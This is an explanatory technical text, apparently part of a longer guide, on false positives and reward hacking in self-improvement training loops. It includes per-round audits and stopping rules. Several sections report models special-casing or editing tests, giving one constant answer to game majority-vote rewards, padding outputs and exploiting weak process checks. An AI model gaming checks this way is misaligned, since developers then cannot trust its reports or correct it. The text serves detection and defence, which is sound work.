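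The rate of false positives depends heavily on the model and the problems, so a rate from one study is a poor guide to the rate in another training loop. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* found a significantly higher rate for general models than for specialised maths models on AIME, a difficult competition. This would be expected if weaker models find fewer sound solutions but reach correct answers by unsound reasoning about as often.

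The sampling method matters too, as *Beyond Human Data* found with rationalization, though the paper gives no figure for the increase.

The LessWrong post gives a rough error rate for one code filter. A language-model judge removed special-cased programs from a dataset, and a manual check then found two or three it had missed. The final dataset had 146 samples, so at least 1% to 2% of the programs the judge accepted were false positives.

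### When false positives persist and when they grow

On a single problem, as in the pencil example, selection does not change the ratio of faulty to sound solutions if both always pass. The faulty share of the whole training set can still rise, because hard problems supply more of the set as the policy learns to pass them. Suppose a policy produces sound solutions on 80% of attempts at an easy problem and 3% of attempts at a hard one, and faulty solutions that pass on another 2% of attempts at each. From 100 samples of each problem, the filter keeps 87 solutions, of which 4 (4.6%) are faulty. If the next policy passes both problems on every attempt, each supplies half of the training set. The faulty share then rises to 21%, because 40% of the solutions to the hard problem are faulty. It stays constant after that. With a cap of 10 solutions per problem, part of the rise would come earlier,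 and the faulty share would be about 15% in the first round.

A shortcut keeps becoming more common over rounds only if it passes more often than honest attempts do, like the exploits in the reweighting example. Special-casing the tests can pass more often when some of the tests are wrong. Guessing usually passes less often than careful reasoning, so it tends to become rarer.

### Shortcuts that spread between problems

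These calculations treat each problem separately, but a model uses the same weights for all of them. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied how this sharing affects false positives in reinforcement learning with a verifier. They used 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and a transformer with about 100,000 parameters. The only possible answers were the 100 two-digit strings, so they could calculate the exact probability that the model would give each one.

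Li, Pandey and Chen used a verifier that accepted the correct answer and one designated wrong string for each problem. Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned to give these wrong strings occasionally. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong string, from one to all 64, while the verifier's error rate stayed the same.

| | Separate wrong string for each problem | One wrong string for all 64 |
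| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong share of accepted answers before training | about 13% | about 13% |
| Wrong share after training | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| True accuracy after training | 97.4% | 84.0% |
| Change in wrong share at triple the learning rate | −9.8 points | +60.0 points |
| Change in wrong share with GRPO | −10.3 points | +66.3 points |

Training suppressed errors specific to one problem, but its effect on the shared error depended on the settings. At the lower learning rate, the ten runs ended with wrong shares between 2% and 56%, with a median slightly below the starting level. At triple that learning rate, the wrong share rose in all ten runs. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing a string made almost no difference, so the effect of that number came from sharing weights across problems.

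A simplified version of their analysis explains the direction. Suppose the policy gives the wrong string with the same probability p on every problem, and its overall pass rate is V. Where the verifier accepts the string, training pushes its probability up in proportion to p(1 − V). Where the verifier rejects it, training pushes it down in proportion to pV. If the verifier accepts the string on a fraction u of the problems, the average push is

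p[u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V] = p(u − V).

The string therefore becomes more likely when u exceeds the pass rate. A shortcut that works on 60% of problems would spread while the policy's pass rate is below 60%, then decline once the pass rate rises above that. In a real model, problems don't count equally, because the effect depends on where the policy already uses the shortcut and on how strongly training on one problem affects another. Even accounting for both factors, the analysis predicted the direction of the cross-problem effect for only 70% of individual problems, because other effects of sharing weights were about as large.

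The same push should occur at the start of a rejection-sampling loop. If there is no cap on solutions per problem, the first round of fine-tuning on the kept samples initially moves the policy in the same direction as a policy-gradient update. Raising the probability of accepted strings lowers the probability of rejected ones. Li, Pandey and Chen did not test such a loop, and later rounds may behave differently.

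Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that earlier studies may disagree because they differ in whether errors are shared across tasks. In work they cite by Zhang (2026), flawed test suites rewarded wrong programs that the base model was already writing, and training did not make those programs more common on each task. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning amplified a hack, editing the test file, after fine-tuning on data containing about 1% hacks. That hack worked on every task, while the flaws in Zhang's test suites were specific to each task. Li, Pandey and Chen present their explanation as a hypothesis, since neither study measured how far the errors were shared. The shortcuts in their own experiments were also planted, and each was a single identical string, which is much simpler than a shared habit of bad reasoning.

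### Learning to hack from data without hacks

Removing every false positive may not be enough either. Azarbal and colleagues, in the LessWrong post, gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. Their procedure had three steps:

1. They sampled programs using a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. It did so 28% of the time.
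2. They drew ten samples per problem, selected programs that did not special-case, and removed any remaining hacks.
3. They fine-tuned the model on the remaining 146 samples with the system prompt removed.

The resulting model special-cased significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. Hacking fell when the training data still included the system prompt.

Azarbal and colleagues think the cause is the reasoning that came before the code. The reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the training samples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one sample, the model considered adding a special case to get around an incorrect test, then wrote an honest program. Fine-tuning reinforced this reasoning along with the honest program. The training data did not include the system prompt, so nothing in the data explained why the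 model was considering special cases.

The same samples also increased hacking in GPT-4o. They reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, but training with the system prompt reduced it more. So the effect did not depend entirely on a model learning from its own outputs. Hacks that the judge missed probably do not explain the effect, because Azarbal and colleagues first saw it in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. They did not test training on the programs alone, which would have shown more directly whether the reasoning was responsible. They think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

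Rationalization in STaR works similarly. The developer samples with a hint in the prompt, filters by outcome, and removes the hint for training. The model is then trained to answer the plain question with reasoning that made sense only with the hint, such as asserting the marked option without an argument.

STaR differs from the coding experiment in that its hint supplies a correct answer and does not encourage cheating. The coding experiment's filter was accurate about what it checked, whereas a hinted attempt in STaR can pass by copying the answer. Rationalization also improved GPT-J's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, so any harm from poor reasoning was smaller than the benefit of extra training examples. The coding experiment had only one round of training, so it can't show whether the effect would grow over repeated rounds.

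The experiment gives developers cause to read the reasoning in their training data whenever the sampling prompt differs from the training prompt. In later work, Azarbal and others describe the reverse procedure, in which the sampling prompt discourages misbehaviour and the training prompt is more tolerant of it.

### The cost to calibration

Training only on successes may also distort a model's confidence, even if every success is genuine. Yeom and colleagues call this the calibration cost of STaR-style training. They measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Of their six models, only the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model became much worse calibrated.

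That model also became more likely to give a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one. The probability rose from 68% to 77%, even as the model's confidence moved further from its actual accuracy. If a developer uses confidence as a second filter, keeping the more confident half of the solutions depends only on their ranking, which had improved, but a fixed threshold such as 90% would need checking in every round because it depends on the confidence level itself. Rescaling the confidence scores undid only about two-thirds of the increase in calibration error.

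Good calibration would not solve the problem of false positives. Yeom and colleagues ask about the answer, so a model can be rightly confident in a correct answer it reached by faulty reasoning.

### Stronger tests, process checks and proof checkers

To detect false positives, a developer needs information from outside the verifier, such as new tests or a reader who understands the subject. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that when the verifier is the only source of information about correctness, even a complete training record, with every output, probability and gradient, doesn't help detect them. The same record is consistent with different answers to which accepted outputs are correct.

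For code, the simplest source is more tests, kept out of the prompt. The program that ignores x passes about two-thirds of tests with random inputs, so its chance of passing ten such tests is about 1.7%. Hidden tests also catch programs that hard-code the answers to the visible ones. Adding tests does not fix a wrong one, which still rejects every correct program. Developers should therefore inspect problems where the only passing programs refer to specific test inputs.

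If there isn't time to fix every fault, the *Wrong the Same Way* experiments suggest starting with errors that the model makes on many problems. Li, Pandey and Chen compared two corrections to a verifier with both kinds of flaw. One removed a wrong string shared by all 64 problems, and the other removed a different wrong string from each problem. Each correction eliminated 64 errors, but removing the shared string gave true accuracy 8 points higher at the lower learning rate and 38 points higher at triple that rate. A gap of about 6 points also appeared without shared weights, so only the larger difference is good evidence for their explanation. The verifier's pass rate stayed above 97% in every case and did not reveal the difference.

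Process checks examine the reasoning as well as the answer. The auditing prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), for example, tells a language model to check a solution step by step and find the first flaw, even if the final answer is correct. Suppose 40% of the solutions that match the answer key are faulty. A judge that catches 80% of the faulty solutions and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones would reduce the faulty share to about 13%. Any flaw that the judge consistently misses would also get through in later rounds.

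Models can also learn to exploit a process check. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to explain decisions by citing the features that determined them. With an exact check of the explanations, the average true score on new cases rose from 0.731 to 0.871 over two runs. With a weaker check, which tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, the model learned to cite unnecessary features. One explanation cited eight when only three mattered. The explanations did not become noticeably longer, so a limit on length would not have caught this. Rewarding only the outcome gave no learning signal in 137 of 150 training steps, and the true score drifted down to 0.714.

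Formal proof checkers provide the most reliable process check. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, a computer checks that every step follows from the rules, so a proof with two errors that cancel cannot pass. Zelikman and colleagues cite earlier work that trained a model on Lean proofs in a similar loop, but they point out that many domains don't meet its requirements, which include translating each problem into the formal language. Errors can still enter during translation. If a developer accidentally gives a theorem contradictory assumptions, the checker will accept a valid proof of any conclusion, and the loop will train the model on a correct proof of the wrong statement.

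## When the model judges its own outputs

Many tasks have no answer key, test suite or proof checker, and collecting human preferences for every round is expensive. A developer can instead use the model to filter its own outputs. In majority voting, the most common answer among the model's samples becomes the label. In self-rewarding, the model scores its outputs against a written rubric and trains on the resulting preferences.

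### Majority voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, began as a way to get better answers at test time. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) suggested using it to produce training data, and Huang, Gu and colleagues did so later that year in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They gave PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, training questions without answers, and the model wrote 32 solutions to each. They then fine-tuned it on every solution that reached the most common answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

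Training raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 73.5% with one solution per problem, and from 74.4% to 82.1% with a vote over many solutions. A single solution after training was almost as accurate as a vote had been before.

Wrong labels did little harm partly because they came with fewer training texts. Huang and colleagues found that when the most common answer was wrong, fewer solutions usually supported it. If 28 of 32 solutions to one problem agree on a right answer and only 10 of 32 solutions to another agree on a wrong one, the problems supply 28 and 10 texts respectively. A cap of 10 solutions per problem, as in ReST-EM, would remove this protection.

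They ran only one round, after which the best sampling temperature for voting had risen from 0.7 to 1.2. They attribute this to the model's outputs becoming less varied. A second round at 0.7 would have had less variety to choose from.

### A right vote and a wrong vote

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for repeated voting. Let p be the probability of the leading answer and β the strength of a KL penalty that holds the policy near its previous version. If each round trains the policy to the optimum for that round's vote, the new probability is

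p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the leading answer by e^(1/β), and the probabilities of all other answers shrink in proportion. Suppose e^(1/β) is 2, and on each of two problems the leading answer starts at 40% and the runner-up at 35%. The leading answer is right on the first problem, and the runner-up is right on the second.

| After round | Accuracy when the right answer leads | Accuracy when a wrong answer leads |
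| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% |
| 4 | 91% | 5% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% |

Agreement with the vote rises from 40% to 96% on both problems, so a developer without labels can't tell the two problems apart. He and colleagues prove that if the leading answer never changes, the policy converges on it. Accuracy over a set of problems then converges to the accuracy of the first vote.

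Average accuracy can therefore rise while the model loses the ability to solve some problems. If the right answer is the model's most common answer on half the problems, average accuracy rises from 37.5% to 49% in five rounds. If that is true of only 30% of problems, the average falls from 36.5% towards 30%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty, so the risk is greater on hard problem sets.

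The table also assumes that the vote always picks the policy's most probable answer. With 32 samples, the runner-up in this example has about a 37% chance of beating the leader in the first vote. If it does, its probability rises to 52% and the former leader's falls to 30%, so sampling error in a single vote can determine which answer the policy learns.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this sampling error from the error of a policy that favours a wrong answer. For a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the probability that one sample is right. The chance that m samples produce a different winner from the policy's true favourite is at most

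exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

With 33 samples, the vote is wrong at most 7% of the time if ρ is 70%, and at least 93% of the time if ρ is 30%. In the second case, drawing more samples makes a wrong vote even more likely. Wang and colleagues propose a method that trains more cautiously on problems where the vote is split. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 settings, but it addresses only the sampling error. They point out that a wrong answer with a decisive lead can look highly reliable, and that detecting it generally requires outside information.

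### What happens under prolonged training

A policy can also increase agreement among its answers by giving the same answer to every problem, a case the table does not account for. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, where they used majority votes in online reinforcement learning. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and a solution earned a reward of 1 if it matched the majority answer and 0 otherwise. They ran the same training with answer keys for comparison. The training problems came from MATH, past AIME competitions, or DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, and the test problems came from other competition sets.

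At its peak, training on votes roughly doubled the base model's test accuracy. With the MATH and AIME problems, it did about as well as training with answer keys. With DAPO, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with answer keys, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that the answer keys eventually produced, and then collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed when training on MATH continued for more than two epochs.

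The reward jumped as accuracy fell, because the model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues note that this behaviour is optimal under the reward, since identical answers always match the vote. A constant answer is the extreme case of the shared errors in the multiplication experiments by Li, Pandey and Chen, because it eventually wins the vote on every problem.

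Three changes helped. Labelled answers for 1% of DAPO were enough to identify the peak, so that training could stop there. Training on the easiest third of the problems prevented the collapse for at least three epochs, even when the researchers chose those problems by how strongly the samples agreed, which needs no labels. Collecting all the votes from the base model in advance kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. A likely reason is that fixed labels differ from problem to problem, so the model can't earn reward on every problem by always giving the same answer.

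Other experiments suggest that tuning can delay the collapse but rarely prevents it. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on DAPO with majority voting and with four rewards based on the model's own confidence. Performance rose and then fell in nearly every setting, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data. How the model failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short responses, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy produced repetition.

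Stability also depends on the starting model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a Qwen model specialised for maths stayed stable under majority voting, and only on maths problems. When a general Qwen model of the same size was trained on science questions, its reward rose sharply and then its performance got worse. The early gains that Shafayat and colleagues report also come from a maths-specialised Qwen model, so they may not be typical.

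### Can wrong votes cancel out?

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that most wrong votes do little harm because each training update combines many problems. They estimate that, at practical batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems in the batch account for the rest. If errors on different problems push the model in unrelated directions, their sum grows only with the square root of the number of problems. The useful part of the update grows in proportion to the number of problems because it has a shared direction. Once a batch is large enough, quadrupling the number of problems therefore halves the error relative to the useful part.

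One experiment compared updates computed from votes with updates computed from answer keys on the same samples. On all five models, the two updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, after a correction for the choice of problems. Reversing 20% of the answer key's verdicts at random did not change the update's direction. But reversing the same share by a rule based on response length reduced the cosine similarity with the correct update from 1 to 0.29, and at 31% the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

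Cancellation helps explain how training on majority votes can correct answers that the vote gets wrong. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave a wrong majority answer to 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 steps of training on votes from other problems, its majority answer was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as chance differences between samples would produce. He and colleagues found a similar contrast with a confidence reward. When they trained on one problem at a time, the model's preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only 3 of 25 problems. But training on problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers still corrected the model's answers to two other problems.

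These results are consistent with the collapse, because errors cancel only while they are unrelated. Wilson and colleagues stopped after 20 steps of 256 problems, or 5,120 problems, whereas accuracy on DAPO peaked after 6,400 to 9,600. Shafayat and colleagues also used only 16 problems per step. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared signal starts to dominate at around 37 to 50 problems, though for a different model. Even in their short run, errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

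Training with answer keys also remained more effective than training on votes. On MATH-500, a test set of 500 problems, accuracy with a vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on votes and to 84.5% after training with answer keys.

The two studies disagree about fixed labels. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the frozen base model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current model, but training on them produced far less of the useful update. Fixed labels may slow learning at first and prevent collapse later, which could explain the disagreement, but neither study tests this.

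Rejection sampling fine-tuning also mixes many problems in each batch, so some wrong votes should cancel out. But it often makes several passes over the same texts, and Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when training returns to the same problems.

### Self-rewarding models

Voting needs short answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for letters, advice or other open-ended writing. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B judge its own outputs of this kind. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of judging. They produced the judging examples with a form of rejection sampling, in which a model wrote evaluations of human responses and the researchers kept those that ranked the responses as people had.

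In each later iteration, the policy served as its own reward model for a round of iterative DPO. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts, and the policy wrote four responses to each. The policy scored each response three times on a scale of 0 to 5, and the researchers averaged the scores. The scoring rubric adds points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.

| Iteration | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average response length | Judge's agreement with human rankings | GSM8K accuracy |
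| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (human data only) | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% | 59.3% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% | 57.7% |

The win rate doubled, but responses became more than twice as long. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain, because GPT-4 decided the wins and judges tend to rate longer responses higher. They also compared responses to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and preferred those from later iterations. This suggests the improvement was real, though length can influence people too. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether reward hacking occurred. Gains were smallest on maths and reasoning, and accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly.

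Preference pairs were essential. When Yuan and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on 11,254 responses that it had given full marks, it did no better than the supervised baseline. They don't explain the difference, but the judge's scores may have been too coarse. When many responses get full marks, the scores give little indication of which is best, while a preference pair gives the policy a better and a worse response to the same prompt.

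Preference training also changes how a bias can grow. Rejection sampling fine-tuning imitates the kept responses, so a policy that learns them perfectly writes responses of about the same length. DPO rewards the policy for widening the difference between winners and losers. If winners are usually a little longer, the policy may learn to write responses longer than any it has seen. The reweighting formula for rejection sampling therefore doesn't predict how fast a bias will grow in this loop.

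The judge's agreement with people also depended on the rubric it was given. Before training on any judging examples, the model matched the human ranking for 65.1% of response pairs with the additive rubric, but only 26.6% with another five-point rubric that described each score as a separate category.

### Attempts to repair the judge

Later methods try to improve the judge or correct its known biases. In *Meta-Rewarding*, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it, the same model writes responses, scores them and evaluates its own judgements. These evaluations help train it as a judge. The method also limits the judge's preference for long responses. It responds to the concern that a policy can learn to exploit a judge that has stopped improving.

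A policy trained with DPO can also score responses without a judging prompt. Its implicit reward is β·ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], where π_ref is the reference policy, so it measures how much training has raised the probability of a response. A developer can correct this score for length by subtracting a fixed amount per token. Suppose a 400-token response scores 2.0 and a 900-token one scores 2.6. With a penalty of 0.002 per token, the scores become 1.2 and 0.8, and the shorter response ranks higher. If the extra 500 tokens were useful, the worse response now ranks first. The penalty also leaves any biases the developer hasn't noticed uncorrected.

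Several methods look for agreement between different judgements by the same model. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to make the model's internal reward signals agree, and its judging prompt tells the model to ignore length. *ConsistRM* (2026) trains a reward model on its own labels, each of which combines the model's current preference with its labels for the same example from earlier iterations. This should make sudden changes in the judge's standard less likely, but a bias present from the start would affect both old and new labels.

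Voting methods have similar safeguards. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one that filters out uncertain labels and another, TTRL-Guard, that intervenes when correct answers begin to disappear from the vote. It concludes that these safeguards reduce how much training reinforces existing mistakes, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

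*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual reasoning steps in maths problems, because earlier self-rewarding methods performed poorly at maths. A single step may be easier to check than a whole solution, provided the model can recognise the kind of error the step contains.

### Is judging easier than generating?

Self-improvement depends on a model being better at choosing among its outputs than at producing a good one on the first attempt. Shafayat and colleagues credit Song and others with formalising this difference as the generation-verification gap. In the number puzzle Countdown, for example, finding a sequence of operations that reaches a target requires a search, but checking a proposed sequence takes only a short calculation.

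A related account, credited to Huang, Block and others, describes self-improvement as sharpening. Training concentrates probability on outputs that the model already favours, so that one sample becomes as good as the best of many. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop of this kind that rewards each response with its log-probability under the current policy. If each round maximises this reward with a KL penalty of strength 1 towards the current policy, the new probabilities are proportional to the squares of the old ones. An answer at 40% is at first 1.14 times as likely as one at 35%, but after five rounds it is about 72 times as likely, whether or not it is right. The paper's theoretical guarantees apply to this reward, so they don't show that a rubric-based judge is safe.

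With majority voting, developers who have some labelled problems can measure the gap directly by subtracting the accuracy of a single sample from the accuracy of the vote. For PaLM on GSM8K, the gap was 17.9 points before training and 8.6 points after. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, 20 steps of training on votes raised single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 points but the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by only 2.6, so the gap shrank by about 21 points. Most of the gain came from the model giving the answer on its first attempt that it would previously have chosen by vote, as the sharpening account predicts.

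The gap can close because the policy has learned all it can from its judge, or because its samples have become too similar for selection to matter. In the second case, the model may still be wrong on many problems. A gap can stay open if the judge improves along with the policy, but the evidence for this is limited. In the self-rewarding experiment, most of the judge's measured improvement came from training on judging examples derived from human rankings, which raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two self-rewarding iterations added only 3 more points.

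Even the 3-point gain doesn't show that the judge stayed accurate as the policy changed. Yuan and colleagues tested the judge on human-written responses, but the training loop used it to compare the policy's own responses, which were getting longer. A judge could get better at ranking human-written responses and still overrate long ones from the policy. Comparing its rankings of the policy's latest outputs with people's rankings would show whether it was still accurate.

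A judge with the same knowledge as the policy will also make many of the same mistakes. If a model has learned an invalid formula, it may use the formula in its solutions and approve it when judging them. Tests and proof checkers avoid this problem because their verdicts don't depend on what the model has learned. A study by He and colleagues reports preliminary evidence that training based on such differences between solving and checking can keep improving a model without the collapse they saw with voting and confidence rewards.

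## Checking each round and deciding when to stop

A rising acceptance rate or proxy score can mean either that the policy is improving or that it is learning to exploit its filter. To tell which, a developer needs a second measure of quality and people to read some of the outputs.

### A check for one round

Before the first round, the developer sets aside some test prompts and chooses a second measure that will never help to select training outputs. It might be human ratings, hidden tests or a reward model trained on different data. The check in each round then has six steps:

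1. *Inspect the training set.* Before fine-tuning, read a random sample of the outputs that the filter kept.
2. *Compare the policies.* After fine-tuning, have the old and new policies answer the same held-out prompts at the same temperature. Score both with the second measure, and count how many answers got better and how many got worse.
3. *Read random outputs.* Have people read about 50 of the new policy's outputs without seeing the proxy scores, and record each kind of failure.
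4. *Read top-scored outputs.* Draw 64 outputs for each of about 20 held-out prompts, and read the one that the filter scores highest for each prompt. A yes/no verifier has no top scores, so read outputs that pass on the hardest problems instead.
5. *Log the other signals.* Record the acceptance rate, output length, diversity and KL divergence from the original policy.
6. *Save the round.* Keep the policy, the version of the filter and all the samples, including rejected ones.

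Using the same prompts for both policies makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose 20 of 200 answers change from right to wrong and 6 change from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 7 points, with a standard error of about 2.5 points. If each policy had answered a different set of 200 prompts, the standard error would be about 4 points, and the fall could plausibly be due to chance.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) made this kind of comparison after training a legal reasoning model with GRPO. On 320 held-out examples, 141 answers changed from right to wrong and 4 changed from wrong to right. The answers also grew by an average of 86 words and used more citations and legal jargon, so a reader who judged them by style might have thought they had improved.

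The top-scored outputs give a preview of later rounds. In the idealised arithmetic, the best of 64 samples is what the policy would write after two rounds of best-of-8. However, a high score is only weak evidence that a particular output is an exploit. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a threshold on the proxy score separates hacked outputs from others. The threshold scored between 0.58 and 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper's own detector, which uses features of a reconstructed reward model, scored between 0.86 and 0.91, but it needs examples of hacks the developer already knows about.

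Each signal has a different weakness:

| Signal | What it can show | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second measure | Quality stalling while the proxy rises | Rare failures, and errors it shares with the filter |
| Random outputs | How common a visible failure is | Rare failures, and faults that readers don't recognise |
| Top-scored outputs | Failures that later rounds may amplify | How common those failures are now |
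| Acceptance rate | How much the filter still rejects | Whether the accepted outputs are good |
| Length | Padding, or answers that have become too short | Whether the extra words are useful |
| Diversity | Whether later rounds will have much to choose from | Whether the remaining answers are right |
| KL divergence | How far the policy has moved | Whether the change was an improvement |

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), which trained a model to judge answers about images, used both an acceptance rate and a small audit. The share of generated training data that passed its filter rose from 19% to 43% by the fourth iteration. In a blind reading of 20 examples, the reasoning was better in later iterations in 11 cases and in early ones in 2. This is reasonable evidence that the reasoning typically improved, but a fault that affects 5% of outputs has a 36% chance of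 not appearing in a sample of 20.

A policy can get worse while its reported KL divergence stays small. In the early steps of the legal experiment, accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33% while the logged KL stayed below 0.01 nats. Software for GRPO often averages KL over tokens. If it did so here, the final value of 0.007 would mean a divergence of about 2 nats for a 300-token answer. Developers need to know which figure their software reports before they can set a useful limit.

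A loss of diversity can explain why a loop has stopped improving. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that self-improvement without new information typically levels off after two or three rounds, possibly because the model converges on wrong answers to some questions. Developers can track diversity with pass@k and the number of distinct answers per prompt. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) also recommends testing on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

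### How many outputs to read

In the worked example, 1% of the starting policy's outputs are exploits, and the filter keeps them more often than good outputs. If a share p of outputs are exploits, a random sample of 50 contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^50:

| After round | Good outputs | Exploits | Chance of an exploit among 50 outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 29% | 1% | 39% |
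| 1 | 65% | 4% | 87% |
| 2 | 83% | 9% | 99% |
| 3 | 82% | 16% | over 99% |

The average gives a much later warning. With 50 outputs, the standard error of the good share is about 5 points, so the fall from 83% to 82% in round 3 is too small to detect. The developer would have to read about 12,000 outputs in each round for a one-point fall to be twice its standard error. An audit of 50 would probably not show a clear fall until round 5, when 61% of outputs are good and 39% are exploits.

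The average score rises in the first two rounds even though exploits increase ninefold, so counting failures by type gives an earlier warning than the average does.

Reading the training set gives a warning one round earlier still. Exploits make up 1% of the first samples but 4% of those the filter keeps, so someone who read 50 kept outputs would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one exploit before any fine-tuning.

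These figures assume that readers recognise every exploit. If they miss half, the chances of finding at least one fall to 22% at the start, 64% after round 1 and 91% after round 2. The exploits in the example might be answers that cite invented sources, which readers could recognise only by looking up the sources.

An audit that finds no exploits is also limited evidence. If 50 outputs contain none, the true share of outputs with exploits could still be almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a share above 1% takes about 300 outputs with no exploits.

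Finding one exploit does not show that exploits are spreading, since the starting policy already produced a few. But once the developer knows what the exploit looks like, a program or a judge told to look only for that exploit may be able to check 1,000 outputs from each saved policy. A sample of that size would clearly show a rise from 1% to 4%.

### When to stop and how far to go back

Stopping rules matter because loops often run past their best point. *Better, Faster* (2026) extended STaR and ReST-EM to five iterations on medical exam questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy rose and then fell with both methods, and the paper suggests the drop may come from overfitting to easy problems.

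Similar declines occur in online reinforcement learning. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a medical run in which the reward came from a checklist of requirements. The gold score, measured on a different set of medical questions, peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600, it had fallen to about 28%, while the proxy score had risen about 12 points to 72%. A 3-point fall could easily go undetected on a small test set.

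A developer can turn the check into four rules:

- If the second measure improves and no kind of failure is growing, run another round.
- If the proxy rises but the second measure does not, pause and repeat the audit on new outputs. If there is still no improvement, stop and keep the earlier policy.
- If the second measure clearly falls, return to an earlier policy and find the cause before continuing.
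- If a serious failure becomes more common, do the same even if the average is still rising.

The pause in the second rule should come before the policy generates more training data. Otherwise, the next training set may contain more of whatever the filter scores too highly.

For noisy scores, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose in *EvalStop* to stop after two consecutive falls in a held-out score and keep the best checkpoint. In their simulations, 98% of the runs this rule stopped were hacking the reward, and it stopped 1.5% of healthy runs. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught 38% of the hacking runs and stopped 25% of the healthy ones. The simulator used quality curves that they constructed, so these rates may not apply to real training.

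Waiting for two falls is also slow when a loop has only three or four rounds. The developer can instead test several checkpoints within each round. In the simulator, testing after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computation, while testing after every 30% saved less than 1%.

Stopping a little late does not always reduce the true reward by much. In the toy model in *Critical-State RL* (2026), for example, the true reward peaks at 0.565. Stopping according to the true reward gave 0.560 on average, and stopping when the proxy levelled off gave 0.547. Running to the end gave 0.449. The difference between the two stopping rules would be larger if the true reward fell more steeply, or if the proxy kept rising for longer.

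An overoptimised policy may not recover, so the developer needs saved policies and samples to go back to. Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for loops in which each round continues training from the previous round's policy.

A checkpoint with a lower average score may be the better one to return to. In the worked example, correcting the filter after round 2 and continuing gave 92% good outputs and 6% exploits in the next round. Going back to the round-1 policy and running two rounds with the corrected filter would give 96% good outputs and 2% exploits, but would take one more round.

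### Why the second measure must stay separate

Choosing a checkpoint by its score is also a form of selection. Suppose five checkpoints are equally good, and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will be about 6 points too high on average, because the developer picked the luckiest result. A larger test set reduces this bias, and a final test of the chosen checkpoint on new prompts gives an unbiased estimate.

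The problem is worse if the second measure becomes part of the filter. Training then favours outputs that score well on both measures, including bad outputs that both overrate. Adding the second measure may have improved the filter, but a high score on it is no longer independent evidence that the outputs are good.

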